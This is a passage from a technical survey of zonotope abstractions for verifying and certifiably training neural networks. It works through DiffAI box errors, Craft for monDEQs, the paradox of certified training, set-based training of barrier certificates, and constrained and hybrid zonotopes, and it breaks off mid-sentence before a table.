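Fingerhut and colleagues also report that the zonotope enclosure was 360 times too large on networks with 100 inputs, compared with 1.77 times on networks with 20 inputs. This comparison is weak because at least one of the 100-input networks had failed to learn its task properly, and their own rule excludes such cases from comparisons between methods.

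To test repeated propagation, they trained ordinary networks to predict the water levels in two connected tanks four seconds ahead. They fed each output zonotope back into the network for up to 40 steps, using Girard's method after every step to reduce it to order 20 (40 generators for the two water levels). They ran three networks from 20 starting regions each, for a total of 60 runs per depth.

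With three layers, every enclosure stayed finite. The typical enclosure was 1.3 times too large at the start and 4.3 times too large after 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size exceeded 10⁶ after eleven steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. The size exceeded 1,000 in 41 of the 60 runs and stayed below 10 in the other 19. In 26 runs, the computation eventually failed because the numbers became too large. Meanwhile, the real set of water levels shrank by a factor of more than 10,000.

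This growth is expected from the ReLU formula, because wider ranges lead to larger errors, which widen the ranges further. Once the ranges are much larger than the network's biases, doubling the input zonotope roughly doubles every range and error, so each step multiplies the size by about the same factor. Between steps 11 and 30, the median grew about fortyfold per step.

The two-point bounds stayed close to the real set, but the comparison favours them. They come from a different network, which Fingerhut and colleagues trained to have small bounds. The tanks also suit two-point bounds, because the next water levels never fall when the current ones rise.

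Errors from the activation functions seem to start the divergence, and order reduction only adds to it. Each step ended with a new box, so order reduction could have been the cause. To check this, Fingerhut and colleagues repeated the eight-layer runs with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, both for the tanks and for a pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure after 20 steps about ten times smaller, but for both systems, the median step at which the enclosure first became more than 100 times too large did not change. They did not test zonotopes without any reduction, but keeping even more generators would probably not have helped, since the sizes hardly differed between orders 100 and 200.

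## Why add a box to a zonotope, and does training with zonotopes work?

Order reduction shrinks a generator matrix that has become too wide. A verifier can also keep the matrix from growing by storing the size of an interval error for each neuron and adding each new ReLU error to it instead of creating a new generator. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) called the resulting shape a hybrid zonotope and used it in DiffAI, their system for training networks that are easy to verify.

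Control theorists also use the name "hybrid zonotope" for an unrelated shape, in which some noise symbols may only be −1 or 1. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) use "hybrid" in that sense for a shape with linear constraints and binary generators. The DiffAI shape has neither, so it is safer to call it a hybrid zonotope with box errors.

### What the box saves and what it loses

In a hybrid zonotope with box errors, neuron i has the value

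xᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ₁ε₁ + … + gᵢₘεₘ + dᵢηᵢ.

The number dᵢ is the neuron's box error, which is zero or positive, and ηᵢ is an unknown in [−1, 1] that appears in no other neuron. The range of xᵢ is cᵢ plus or minus the sum of dᵢ and the absolute values of the weights. The set of points is still an ordinary zonotope, since each box error could be written as a generator with a single nonzero entry. The difference is in the rule for affine layers.

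An affine layer with weight matrix W changes the centre and the generators as before. The vector d of box errors becomes |W|d, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is interval arithmetic. For example, a neuron that receives the errors d₁ and d₂ with weights 1 and −1 can be off by up to d₁ + d₂.

For an unstable ReLU, the verifier chooses a slope λ and computes μ as in DeepZ. It multiplies the centre, the weights and the box error by λ, then adds μ to the centre and the box error, so it doesn't need a new generator column. The simplest version, hBox, uses λ = 0 for every unstable neuron, which removes all the neuron's generators and leaves the interval [0, u]. Stable neurons keep their generators.

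In the earlier estimate for the ConvSuper network, with a tenth of its 88,500 neurons unstable, the generator matrix grew from 784 to 9,634 columns. With box errors, it stays at 784 columns throughout, so the matrix products take about a twelfth of the computation.

The small network with class scores p + q + 1 and q shows the price. Its first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its second computes p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b). Writing box errors with a ± sign and using DeepZ's slopes, we get

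p = 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ ± 1.125

q = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ ± 1

Each of these has the same range as in the ordinary zonotope. But the first score is then 2.625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ ± 2.125, and subtracting the second score gives 2.125 + 0.75ε₁ ± 3.125. The lower bound is −1.75, whereas the ordinary zonotope's lower bound of 0.25 proved that the first class wins. The box error of q should cancel in the subtraction, but it counts twice because the box doesn't record that both scores contain the same error.

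The verifier can partly fix this by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer, so that the network computes p + 1 directly. This gives 2.125 + 0.75ε₁ ± 1.125, whose lower bound is 0.25 again. Merging only helps with errors from the last ReLU layer. The error of neuron a enters both p and q, and once the second layer has mixed it into two box errors, the connection between them is lost. The range of p + q is therefore [−1.75, 5] instead of [−1.25, 4.5]. In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer, which is the wrapping effect that RAZeR is meant to limit.

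### Networks defined by a fixed point

The CH-Zonotope of Müller and colleagues also has a box, but for a different reason. They wanted to verify monDEQs, whose hidden state z solves the equation

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

for the input x. The definition of a monDEQ restricts W so that every input has exactly one solution, called its fixed point. A solver finds it by repeating a step s ↦ g(x, s) until s stops changing. The number of steps isn't known in advance, so a verifier can't simply push a set through a fixed list of layers.

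A one-dimensional example shows how to get around this. Let g(x, s) = 0.5s + x, with x between 0.9 and 1.1. For each x, the fixed point is s = 2x, so the true set of fixed points is [1.8, 2.2]. Suppose the verifier starts from the interval [1, 3]. One step gives [1.4, 2.6], which lies inside [1, 3], and this proves that [1.4, 2.6] contains every fixed point. If the real solver starts anywhere in [1, 3], its next value is in [1.4, 2.6]. That is still inside [1, 3], so every later value is in [1.4, 2.6] too. The solver converges to the fixed point, so the fixed point must also be in [1.4, 2.6].

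Every further step gives another valid enclosure, because g maps a fixed point to itself. The next two are [1.6, 2.4] and [1.7, 2.3]. These happen to be nested, but successive enclosures don't have to be.

The starting set matters, though. From the single point 2, the steps give [1.9, 2.1], then [1.85, 2.15], and the intervals keep growing towards [1.8, 2.2], but none fits inside the one before it. If the verifier enlarges the interval to [1.7, 2.3], the next step gives [1.75, 2.25], which fits inside [1.7, 2.3]. Müller and colleagues include such an enlargement in their tool, Craft.

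The usual way to analyse a loop, Kleene iteration, joins the sets from successive steps, so its result also covers values that the solver only passes through. Müller and colleagues compare it with Craft on a monDEQ with two neurons and inputs within 0.05 of (0.2, 0.5). The true output is positive for all these inputs, so the model assigns them all to class 1. Craft proved this, but Kleene iteration could not because its output interval included 0.

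They also tried ordinary zonotopes on the square root routine where Taylor1+ had beaten polyhedra. For numbers between 16 and 20, whose roots lie between 4 and 4.472, Craft's method bounded the root between 3.983 and 4.493, and Kleene iteration bounded it between 3.738 and 4.520. For numbers between 16 and 25, Craft's method gave 3.887 to 5.104, while Kleene iteration found no finite upper bound.

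### A cheap test for containment

This method has to check whether one zonotope lies inside another, in as many dimensions as the network has hidden neurons. Adrian Kulmburg and Matthias Althoff proved in 2021 that this problem is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP. An approximate test by Sadra Sadraddini and Russ Tedrake is almost exact in up to ten dimensions. But it solves a linear program whose number of variables is the product of the two zonotopes' generator counts, so it is too slow for a network.

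The problem is easy if the outer zonotope has a square, invertible generator matrix A. Each point y then corresponds to exactly one vector of noise symbols, A⁻¹(y − c), and y is inside if all entries of that vector are between −1 and 1. An inner zonotope with centre c and generator matrix A′ is contained if the absolute values of the entries in each row of A⁻¹A′ add up to at most 1.

A zonotope with only n generators in n dimensions is a slanted box, which often fits the activations badly. The CH-Zonotope therefore combines an invertible matrix A with box errors d, which gives it twice as many errors to work with. For an inner shape with centre c′, matrix A′ and box errors d′, the test first computes what the outer box fails to cover,

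s = max(0, |c′ − c| + d′ − d), entry by entry,

and treats s as extra generators of the inner shape. Containment holds if, in every row, the absolute entries of A⁻¹A′ and of A⁻¹diag(s) add up to at most 1.

For example, suppose an outer shape has the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a box error of 0.2 in each neuron. The inner shape has the generators (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) and box errors of 0.3 and 0.1, and its centre is 0.2 higher in the second neuron. In terms of the outer generators, (0.5, 0.1) is 0.3 of the first plus 0.2 of the second, and (0.2, 0.4) is 0.3 of the first minus 0.1 of the second. The absolute values of these coefficients add up to 0.6 for the first outer generator and 0.3 for the second. In each neuron, the inner box error plus the centre shift is 0.3, and the outer box covers 0.2 of it. The remaining 0.1 in each neuron adds 0.1 to both totals. The results, 0.7 and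 0.4, are below 1, so the outer shape contains the inner one.

The test can fail even when the outer shape contains the inner one. Suppose the outer shape has the generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) and box errors of 1, which makes it a square of half-width 1.1. A square of half-width 0.5 fits inside. But if the smaller square is stored as the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the totals are 5 and the test fails. This happens because the outer box can only make up for box errors and shifted centres.

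To measure how much precision this loses in practice, Müller and colleagues took the inner and outer shapes that Craft had produced for 100 images on a network with 40 hidden neurons. They measured how far they could enlarge each inner shape before the test by Sadraddini and Tedrake failed. The faster test was only 1.8% less precise on average. Sadraddini and Tedrake's test took more than 10,000 times as long, averaging over 500 seconds per check, and Craft needs hundreds of checks to verify one property.

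Before an affine layer, Craft turns the box errors into generators, which avoids the loss that the |W|d rule causes in DiffAI. The generator matrix then has too many columns to be invertible, so every few steps Craft uses principal component analysis to pick n perpendicular directions and absorbs all the generators into them. This is a form of order reduction, and it keeps the matrix at a constant size however many steps the solver takes.

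### What Craft proved

Müller and colleagues tested local robustness on the first 100 test images of each dataset. Only the images on which a strong attack failed could be robust.

| Images | Hidden layer | Neurons | Radius | Attack failed | Certified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 s |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 s |
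| MNIST | Convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s |

Craft found a containing set for all 100 images on every network, although it isn't guaranteed to find one. It certified most of the images that could be robust on the convolutional networks, but at most about half of such images on the fully connected MNIST networks.

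The best earlier method for monDEQs, SemiSDP, uses semidefinite programming and cannot handle more than 87 hidden neurons. On the 40-neuron network at radius 0.05, it certified 18 images in 196 seconds each, while Craft certified 36 in 17 seconds each. On an 87-neuron network at radius 0.02, SemiSDP certified 92 images in about 20 minutes each, while Craft certified 98 in under three seconds each. Craft's advantage in precision disappeared at larger radii. Both methods certified 5 images on the 87-neuron network at 0.07 and none at 0.1.

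On the 87-neuron network, the full Craft method certified 30 images. With the box but no generators, it still found a containing set for every image but certified none of them. With generators but no box, it certified the same 30 images and took a third longer, so the box does not tighten the final bounds here. The box's main benefit is that the iteration converges for a wider range of solver step sizes. Without it, Müller and colleagues found no step size that worked for some combinations of solver and network. Enlarging the sets affects the results more than adding the box. Without enlargement, Craft found a containing set for only 50 images and certified 9.

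They also trained a monDEQ with 100 hidden neurons on advice from HCAS, a system that tells a pilot which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. By splitting the input space into small regions, Craft proved which advice the network gives on 82.8% of the relevant space. Most of the rest lies, as expected, along boundaries where the advice changes. But Craft also failed to prove the advice in a small pocket in the middle of a region where the network provably advises a strong right turn.

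### Training on the propagated set

DiffAI's box errors were meant for training, where reducing computation matters more than in verification because a training run propagates sets for thousands of images in every pass over the data. A verifier propagates one set per property.

Training with zonotopes usually replaces the ordinary loss with the loss for the worst outputs in the enclosure, computed from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others. In an earlier example, the correct score had the range [1, 3] and a rival's had the range [−0.5, 2.5]. The standard cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31 at the centres, where the scores are 2 and 1, and ln(1 + e^1.5) = 1.70 in the worst case, where they are 1 and 2.5. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the centres apart or by narrowing the ranges. The rules for propagating a zonotope are formulas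 in the network's weights, so backpropagation can compute the gradient as in ordinary training.

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) made this approach work for large networks in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, which extended DiffAI to two deep image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) propagates a zonotope through only some of the layers and searches it for points that the remaining layers misclassify. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) note in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that COLT has to train the network layer by layer, which takes a lot of extra computation.

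In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) argued that most methods of this kind led to difficult optimisation problems and were hard to scale. They had success with a much simpler method, propagating plain intervals, which is now known as interval bound propagation (IBP). It needs only two matrix products per layer, one for the centres and one for the half-widths.

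### Why looser intervals often train better networks

Training with intervals often gives better results than training with zonotopes, even though intervals are nearly useless for verifying an ordinary network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five methods and then certified each network with the method used to train it. To compare tightness, they applied all five methods to one ordinary MNIST network and measured how much each could certify over a range of radii. A higher score means tighter bounds.

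| Method | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 31.5% | out of memory |

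The percentages are the shares of test images certified at radius 0.3 (8/255 for CIFAR-10). CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the output. Intervals had the highest share in all four columns. In a further test on a fully connected FashionMNIST network, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for intervals.

The bounds from hBox are provably never looser than those from intervals, so hBox can certify every image that intervals can certify on the same network. Using hBox to certify the convolutional MNIST network trained with intervals would therefore give at least 86.8%, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%. So a network with a better hBox result exists, and gradient descent on the hBox loss failed to find it.

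Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which they illustrate with a tiny network. The input x lies in [−1, 1], two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, whatever the weight w. The lower bounds on it are:

| Method | General formula for w between −1 and 1 | w = 0 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
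| Intervals | −1 − w | −1 | −1.9 | −2 |
| hBox | −1 − w, but 0 at w = 1 | −1 | −1.9 | 0 |
| DeepZ | −(1 − w²)/2 | −0.5 | −0.095 | 0 |

At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable. hBox then keeps the neurons' generators instead of replacing them with separate intervals. The generators cancel, so the bound jumps from almost −2 to the exact value. The gradient below w = 1 doesn't reflect this jump. The hBox bound there improves as w falls, so gradient descent moves w away from the better solution. Intervals never give a good bound near w = 1, but their bound changes smoothly enough for its gradient to be reliable.

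DeepZ is tight in this example, and its bounds never jump because its ReLU formula approaches the exact rule as a neuron becomes stable. Jovanović and colleagues attribute its poor training results to the other property, sensitivity, which they measure by how complicated the output bounds are as functions of a small change δ in the first layer's weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ multiplies by λ = u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on δ, so its bounds become ratios of polynomials. Each later ReLU and affine layer can multiply the degree of these polynomials by three times the layer width. For a network with three affine layers, two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the degree could reach 60,000, which is an upper limit rather than a typical value. Functions like these can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

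There is fairly direct evidence that enough discontinuities can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues took interval training and widened every range before each ReLU by a constant 1, which lowered the certified share of MNIST images from about 85% to 80.0%. They then made the widening jump up and down as the weights changed, never exceeding 1, so the bounds were tighter than with the constant widening. The certified share was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many.

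The evidence on sensitivity comes mainly from plots of the loss and from DeepZ's results. Knowing whether each method is discontinuous or sensitive also isn't enough to rank the methods. CROWN-IBP (R) is classed as both and DeepZ only as sensitive, yet CROWN-IBP (R) trained better networks in every test. Its bounds are less sensitive than DeepZ's, which may explain the result. If so, the degree of each property matters, not just whether a method has it.

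This is also hard to repair. Jovanović and colleagues generated many variants of the ReLU rules, but none beat intervals. One variant removed CROWN's jumps by holding its lower line fixed, but this made the bounds much looser and the trained networks worse. Mixing methods works better. CROWN-IBP starts training with the tighter bounds and gradually moves to intervals, and it often beats intervals alone.

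### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, one can smooth the loss instead of changing the bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over Gaussian perturbations of those weights. This average has no jumps even if the original loss does.

In the tiny network, the slope of the hBox bound at w = 0.8 is −1, so gradient descent would lower w. If we average the bound over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, some of the noisy weights land beyond 1, where the bound is 0. The slope of the average is about +0.8, so gradient descent would instead raise w, towards the jump.

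Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so the paper tests two ways to estimate its gradient. PGPE uses only the values of the loss at randomly changed weights, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. RGS uses gradients and scales to larger networks. Both improved training with tight bounds, which supports the diagnosis of Jovanović and colleagues. The paper describes this as a step towards overcoming the paradox.

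### Penalising the size of the output set

A different problem, according to Koller and colleagues, is that IBP and DiffAI reduce the output enclosure to its worst point and compute a single gradient there, which throws away most of what a zonotope describes. A later interval method, SABR, propagates a smaller box of inputs so that large errors don't dominate the training. It produces very robust networks, but proving their robustness requires a search that splits the problem into cases and can take exponential time. Koller and colleagues want networks that a single zonotope pass can verify.

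Their set-based training uses the loss

(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/r) · (F-radius of the output zonotope),

where r is the radius of the input region and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The F-radius is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the generator matrix, divided by the number of outputs. It serves as a measure of size because computing a zonotope's volume takes too long.

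The gradient of the F-radius with respect to the generator matrix is proportional to the matrix itself. Training therefore pushes every generator to shrink in proportion to its length, which pulls all the points of the output set towards the centre. Each possible output has its own gradient, so Koller and colleagues call the collection a gradient set.

One drawback of the F-radius is that it also penalises errors that cannot change the predicted class. In the example with the scores 2 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, the sum of the squared error coefficients is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The ε₁ terms contribute 2 of this, although they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. Training to reduce the F-radius would therefore mostly shrink the ε₁ terms.

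Koller and colleagues also tighten the enclosures for tanh and the sigmoid. They replace DeepZ's slope with that of the straight line between the two end points of the graph, and prove that the resulting area is never larger than DeepZ's. For tanh on [−2, 2], the parallelogram's area falls from about 6.6 to 2.3. For the ReLU, the line has the same slope as in DeepZ, u/(u − l), so the loss still contains the ratios that make DeepZ sensitive. Set-based training therefore does not remove the cause that Jovanović and colleagues identified, but Koller and colleagues report that their networks perform competitively with those from other robust training methods and can be verified in polynomial time.

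### Training that ends in a proof

A robust image classifier still needs verification after training, because the loss covers only the training images. For some control problems, the sets used in training can cover every case that matters. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to train networks whose loss also serves as the safety proof.

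A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. B must be positive on all unsafe states and zero or negative on all initial states, and the system's motion must make B decrease wherever B is zero. A system that starts with B at or below zero then can't cross to the positive side. For example, suppose a system moves according to x′ = −x, starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. Then B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate, because B changes at the rate −2x², which is −2 at both points where B is zero.

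For complicated systems, researchers use a neural network as B. Most methods train it on sample states, verify it with a separate solver, and start again if the solver finds a counterexample. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead propagate zonotopes that cover the entire initial and unsafe sets. The loss measures how far the computed bound for each condition is from satisfying that condition. The bounds are sound, so when the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and the system is safe.

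The third condition is the hardest, because the set where B is zero changes whenever the weights change. The method repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts where B cannot be zero. The shared noise symbols help it discard more. Suppose B = 1 + 2ε₁ ± 0.5 on some region, where ε₁ comes from the input. B can be zero only if ε₁ is between −0.75 and −0.25, so the method can discard three quarters of the region. It could not discard any of the region using only the interval [−1.5, 3.5], because that interval contains zero and doesn't show how B depends on ε₁.

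Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran set-based training on 13 benchmarks from ten random starting points each, and every run ended with a valid certificate. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-dimensional linear system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. On the eight-dimensional system, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds on average and set-based training took 1.0 second. Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the benchmarks and slower on four. FOSSIL's largest lead was on a two-dimensional system with exponential terms, where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.0.

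These networks are tiny, with five to ten neurons per hidden layer, and the systems have at most nine dimensions. The success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. A purely linear network succeeded in every run on a four-dimensional linear system but never on the exponential system. On the linear system, networks with one or two nonlinear layers succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the method split the state space.

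## Can constraints, binary generators or polynomial terms remove the error?

The zonotope methods described so far all add an error at each unstable ReLU, whether they store it in a generator or in a box. Three extended forms reduce or remove this error by changing the rules for noise symbols. In a constrained zonotope, the symbols must satisfy linear constraints. In a hybrid zonotope with binary generators, some symbols can only be −1 or 1. In a polynomial zonotope, a neuron's value can depend on products of symbols. These changes allow a tighter enclosure but make it harder to analyze.

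### Constrained zonotopes

Joseph Scott and colleagues introduced constrained zonotopes in 2016 to estimate the state of physical systems and detect faults in them. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) define a constrained zonotope as the set of points c + Gε for which every entry of ε lies in [−1, 1] and ε satisfies the linear equations Aε = b, where A is a matrix and b is a vector.

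The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is not a zonotope, is a constrained zonotope. Its points are

p = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and q = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, with ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ = −1.

Without the equation, p and q would fill a square. Since ε₃ lies in [−1, 1], the equation keeps ε₁ + ε₂ between −2 and 0, so p + q is at most 1. The symbol ε₃ does not appear in p or q and only turns an inequality into an equation.

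A constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex shape with flat faces. Affine layers remain exact because they change only c and G, not the constraints. Intersections also become exact. AI2 can only approximate the result of restricting a zonotope to x ≥ 0, whereas a constrained zonotope gains one more constraint. The union of two shapes is still a problem because it is usually not convex.

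In PyRAT, Lemesle and colleagues use inequalities instead of equations, which saves the extra symbols. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, PyRAT keeps DeepZ's affine form for y and adds two inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. With x = ε₁, DeepZ's form is y = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, and the inequalities become

ε₂ ≥ −1 − 2ε₁ and ε₂ ≥ −1 + 2ε₁.

Together they require ε₂ ≥ 2|ε₁| − 1. In the square of possible (ε₁, ε₂) values, this leaves a triangle with corners (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The affine forms map these corners to the input-output pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph.

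The same happens for any range [l, u]. The upper edge of DeepZ's parallelogram is already the upper edge of the triangle. The lower edge, y = λx, no longer matters, because λx never exceeds the larger of 0 and x. So the remaining points are those with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λ(x − l).

The sum of a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true range of [0, 2]. The constraints raise DeepZ's lower bound on this sum from −1 to 0 but leave the upper bound at 3. Lowering the upper bound to 2 requires the inequality ε₃ + ε₄ ≤ 0. A constrained zonotope could store this inequality, but PyRAT's rule doesn't produce it because it handles one neuron at a time.

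### Computing ranges under constraints

In an ordinary zonotope, a neuron's range is its center plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, because each symbol can reach its limits independently. Without constraints, the lowest value of 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ would be −0.5, at ε₁ = ε₂ = −1, but the constraints exclude that point. Finding the true minimum requires solving a linear program, and a layer of n neurons needs 2n linear programs, one for each end of each range.

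In the earlier ConvSuper estimate, with 8,850 unstable neurons and 9,634 noise symbols, PyRAT's rule would add 17,700 inequalities. A single layer of 10,000 neurons would then need 20,000 linear programs of up to this size. Lemesle and colleagues found that solvers scale poorly to larger networks. Solvers also often don't account for their own rounding errors, so their answers may not be sound.

PyRAT therefore computes a bound that is quicker to find and always valid. Each constraint states that some affine expression is at least 0. Subtracting a positive multiple of that expression from the quantity we want to bound can only lower it, so a lower bound on the difference is also a lower bound on the original quantity. The difference is an ordinary affine form, and the usual formula gives its minimum. For a quantity c + Σgᵢεᵢ and constraints Σᵢ Aₖᵢεᵢ + bₖ ≥ 0, the multipliers mₖ ≥ 0 give the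 lower bound

c − Σₖ mₖbₖ − Σᵢ |gᵢ − Σₖ mₖAₖᵢ|.

In the example, using the constraint y ≥ 0 with a multiplier of 0.5 leaves 0.5y, whose minimum is −0.25. A multiplier of 1 leaves 0, which is the exact bound, and a multiplier of 2 leaves −y, whose minimum is −1. The verifier therefore has to search for good multipliers, which PyRAT does by gradient ascent. It can stop the search at any time, and the best multipliers would give the same bound as the linear program.

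This search closely resembles tuning the slopes in CROWN. Adding y ≥ 0 with multiplier 1 − α to y ≥ x with multiplier α gives y ≥ αx, which is CROWN's lower line with slope α. Constraints of this kind therefore can't overcome the limit that *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* measured for methods that treat one neuron at a time.

### Star sets

Two other verifiers, NNV and nnenum, use star sets, which describe the same kind of shape. A star set consists of the points c + Vα, where the variables α must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the list includes −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for every variable, the star set is a constrained zonotope in PyRAT's form. Any star set whose variables have finite ranges can be rescaled into this form.

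A star-set verifier can either enclose each ReLU in the triangle or handle it exactly by splitting. To split at an unstable neuron, it makes one star with the constraint x ≥ 0, where the output is x, and another with x ≤ 0, where the output is 0. Both cuts are exact, so the union of the final stars is the exact output set. But each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so 30 unstable neurons could produce over a billion stars.

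### Hybrid zonotopes with binary generators

A hybrid zonotope with binary generators describes all these cases in one expression. (It has nothing to do with the box errors in DiffAI.) Bird and colleagues introduced it for physical systems that also contain switches and other logical parts. Its points are

x = c + Gε + Hβ, with Aε + Bβ = b,

where each ε may take any value in [−1, 1] and each binary symbol β must be −1 or 1. Fixing all the binary symbols leaves a constrained zonotope, so with k of them the set is a union of up to 2ᵏ constrained zonotopes.

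Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, use one binary symbol to choose between the two line segments in the graph of a ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, they start with a parallelogram that has both segments as edges:

x = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁.

They then require the same point to lie in one of two shifted copies of this parallelogram, and β selects the copy:

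x = β + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ and y = 0.5β + 0.5ε₃.

If β = 1, setting the two expressions for y equal gives ε₁ = ε₃. Setting those for x equal then gives ε₂ = 2 + ε₄, which is possible only if ε₂ = 1 and ε₄ = −1. So x = y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, which is the sloping segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If β = −1, the equations force ε₁ = −1 and ε₃ = 1, so y = 0 and x = −0.5 + 0.5ε₂, which is the flat segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). The representation uses four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and two equations, and it contains no extra points.

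To represent a whole network, Ortiz and colleagues combine the graphs of all its neurons:

1. Give each neuron its own copy of the ReLU graph, scaled so that it covers every input the neuron can receive.
2. For each neuron, add an equation that sets its ReLU input equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias.
3. Keep only the coordinates for the network's inputs and outputs.

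The result is the exact set of the network's input-output pairs. A network with N neurons needs 4N continuous symbols, N binary symbols and 3N equations. If the inputs come from a zonotope with g generators, the toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) adds g more continuous symbols. The two-neuron network for a + b thus needs 8 + 2 = 10 continuous symbols, 2 binary symbols and 6 equations, and its output range is exactly [0, 2].

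This description grows only linearly with the network because it never lists the 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons. But finding a range or checking whether the set touches an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables may take only certain separate values. This can take exponential time because the solver may have to search through those combinations. Lemesle and colleagues, who also implemented hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT, report that the method works only on small networks for now.

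Unlike a direct MILP encoding, a hybrid zonotope gives a set that one can reuse and combine with others. Ortiz and colleagues build the network's set once and intersect it with a new input region whenever the question changes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) restricts the next state to a target region, which gives exactly the states from which a system with a neural controller enters that region in one step. The hybrid zonotope does not make a single verification question easier, since other verifiers already encode ReLU networks directly as MILPs.

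The set's description grows with each time step. For a linear system with n state variables and a neural controller with N neurons, each step adds 4N continuous symbols, N binary symbols and n + 3N equations. With 100 neurons, ten steps add 1,000 binary symbols.

### Relaxing the binary symbols

MILP solvers relax the problem to avoid trying every combination. They let some binary symbols take any value in [−1, 1], solve the resulting linear program and discard groups of combinations if the solution shows that none can work. They can discard more when the relaxation is tighter.

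For one ReLU on [−1, 1], relaxing β in the construction of Ortiz and colleagues gives exactly the triangle around the graph. If the graph is built over a range [−a, a] wider than the neuron's true range, restricting the neuron's inputs still gives the same exact set, but the triangle's upper bound loosens to y ≤ (x + a)/2. Tight ranges therefore save time even in an exact method.

Glunt and colleagues call a hybrid zonotope sharp if its relaxation is the smallest convex set containing it. Intersections often destroy this property. For example, the set x = β contains only −1 and 1, and its relaxation [−1, 1] is sharp. Intersecting this set with the interval [−0.5, 1] adds the equation β = 0.25 + 0.75ε and leaves only the point 1, but the relaxation still contains every value from −0.5 to 1.

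*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes a construction for neural control systems that gives the tightest convex relaxation. Glunt and colleagues offer the reformulation-linearization technique, which works for any hybrid zonotope. It multiplies the constraints by products of the binary variables and replaces each product with a new variable, which ties the relaxed variables more closely together.

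They tried it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. They wanted the smallest convex region around all inputs with an output of at least 0.5, for example to mark an obstacle on a map. The relaxation of the original set covered the entire input square, so it was useless. The tighter versions needed many more symbols:

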